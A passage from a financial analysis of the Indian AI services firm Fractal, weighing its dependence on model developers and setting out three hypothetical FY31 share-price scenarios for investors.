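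Fractal's main advantage is that it can work with any developer's models. Velamakanni argued that clients want to keep their knowledge in-house and keep operating if they lose access to a model. OpenAI has little reason to recommend Claude, even when Claude is better for a task. Fractal also has thousands of employees who already know how its clients work. Developers may prefer to leave much of this work to partners, since selling access to a model earns more per employee.

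The arrangement could suit both sides for years. But Fractal depends on its partners for models and increasingly for introductions to clients, and those partners can choose among many service companies. In its allotment notice, Fractal warns investors that competitors may copy its AI solutions. A partner that sees which projects succeed would be well placed to do so.

### What a buyer gets

People who buy shares in a "pure-play AI company" probably expect to gain when AI improves. For Fractal's shareholders, that depends on who benefits from the improvement. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes for FY31, starting from Fractal's FY26 revenue. In all three, Fractal issues no more shares, pays no dividends and has spare cash worth about ₹95 a share, the same as in June 2026.

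| Outcome | Annual revenue growth | Net margin in FY31 | P/E ratio | Share price in FY31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows quickly and Fractal keeps part of the saving | 20% | 12% | 30 | about ₹1,720 |
| Demand grows, but clients keep nearly all the saving | 10% | 9% | 22 | about ₹610 |
| Clients and AI developers do much of the work themselves | −5% | 5% | 15 | about ₹110 |

In the best of these cases, the buyer gets the exposure to AI that the label suggests. Revenue grows two and a half times and the margin rises by more than a third, but someone who paid ₹900 would earn only about 14% a year because that price already reflected much of this success.

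If clients keep nearly all the saving, the buyer owns a growing services company but still loses about a third of the investment, because other investors no longer pay a high multiple of its profit. If clients and AI developers take over the work, the buyer loses money as AI improves. A similar fear was already affecting Fractal's share price in February, when the release of a more useful AI product hurt demand for the shares even though Fractal called itself an AI company.

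Slower progress in AI could help Fractal's older business by giving clients fewer ways to replace it. In September 2026, software shares around the world rose after AI executives called for slower development, and HCLTech, Infosys and TCS were among the biggest gainers in Indian IT. Fractal would probably benefit less than these companies, because its high valuation depends on clients rushing to rebuild their work around better models.
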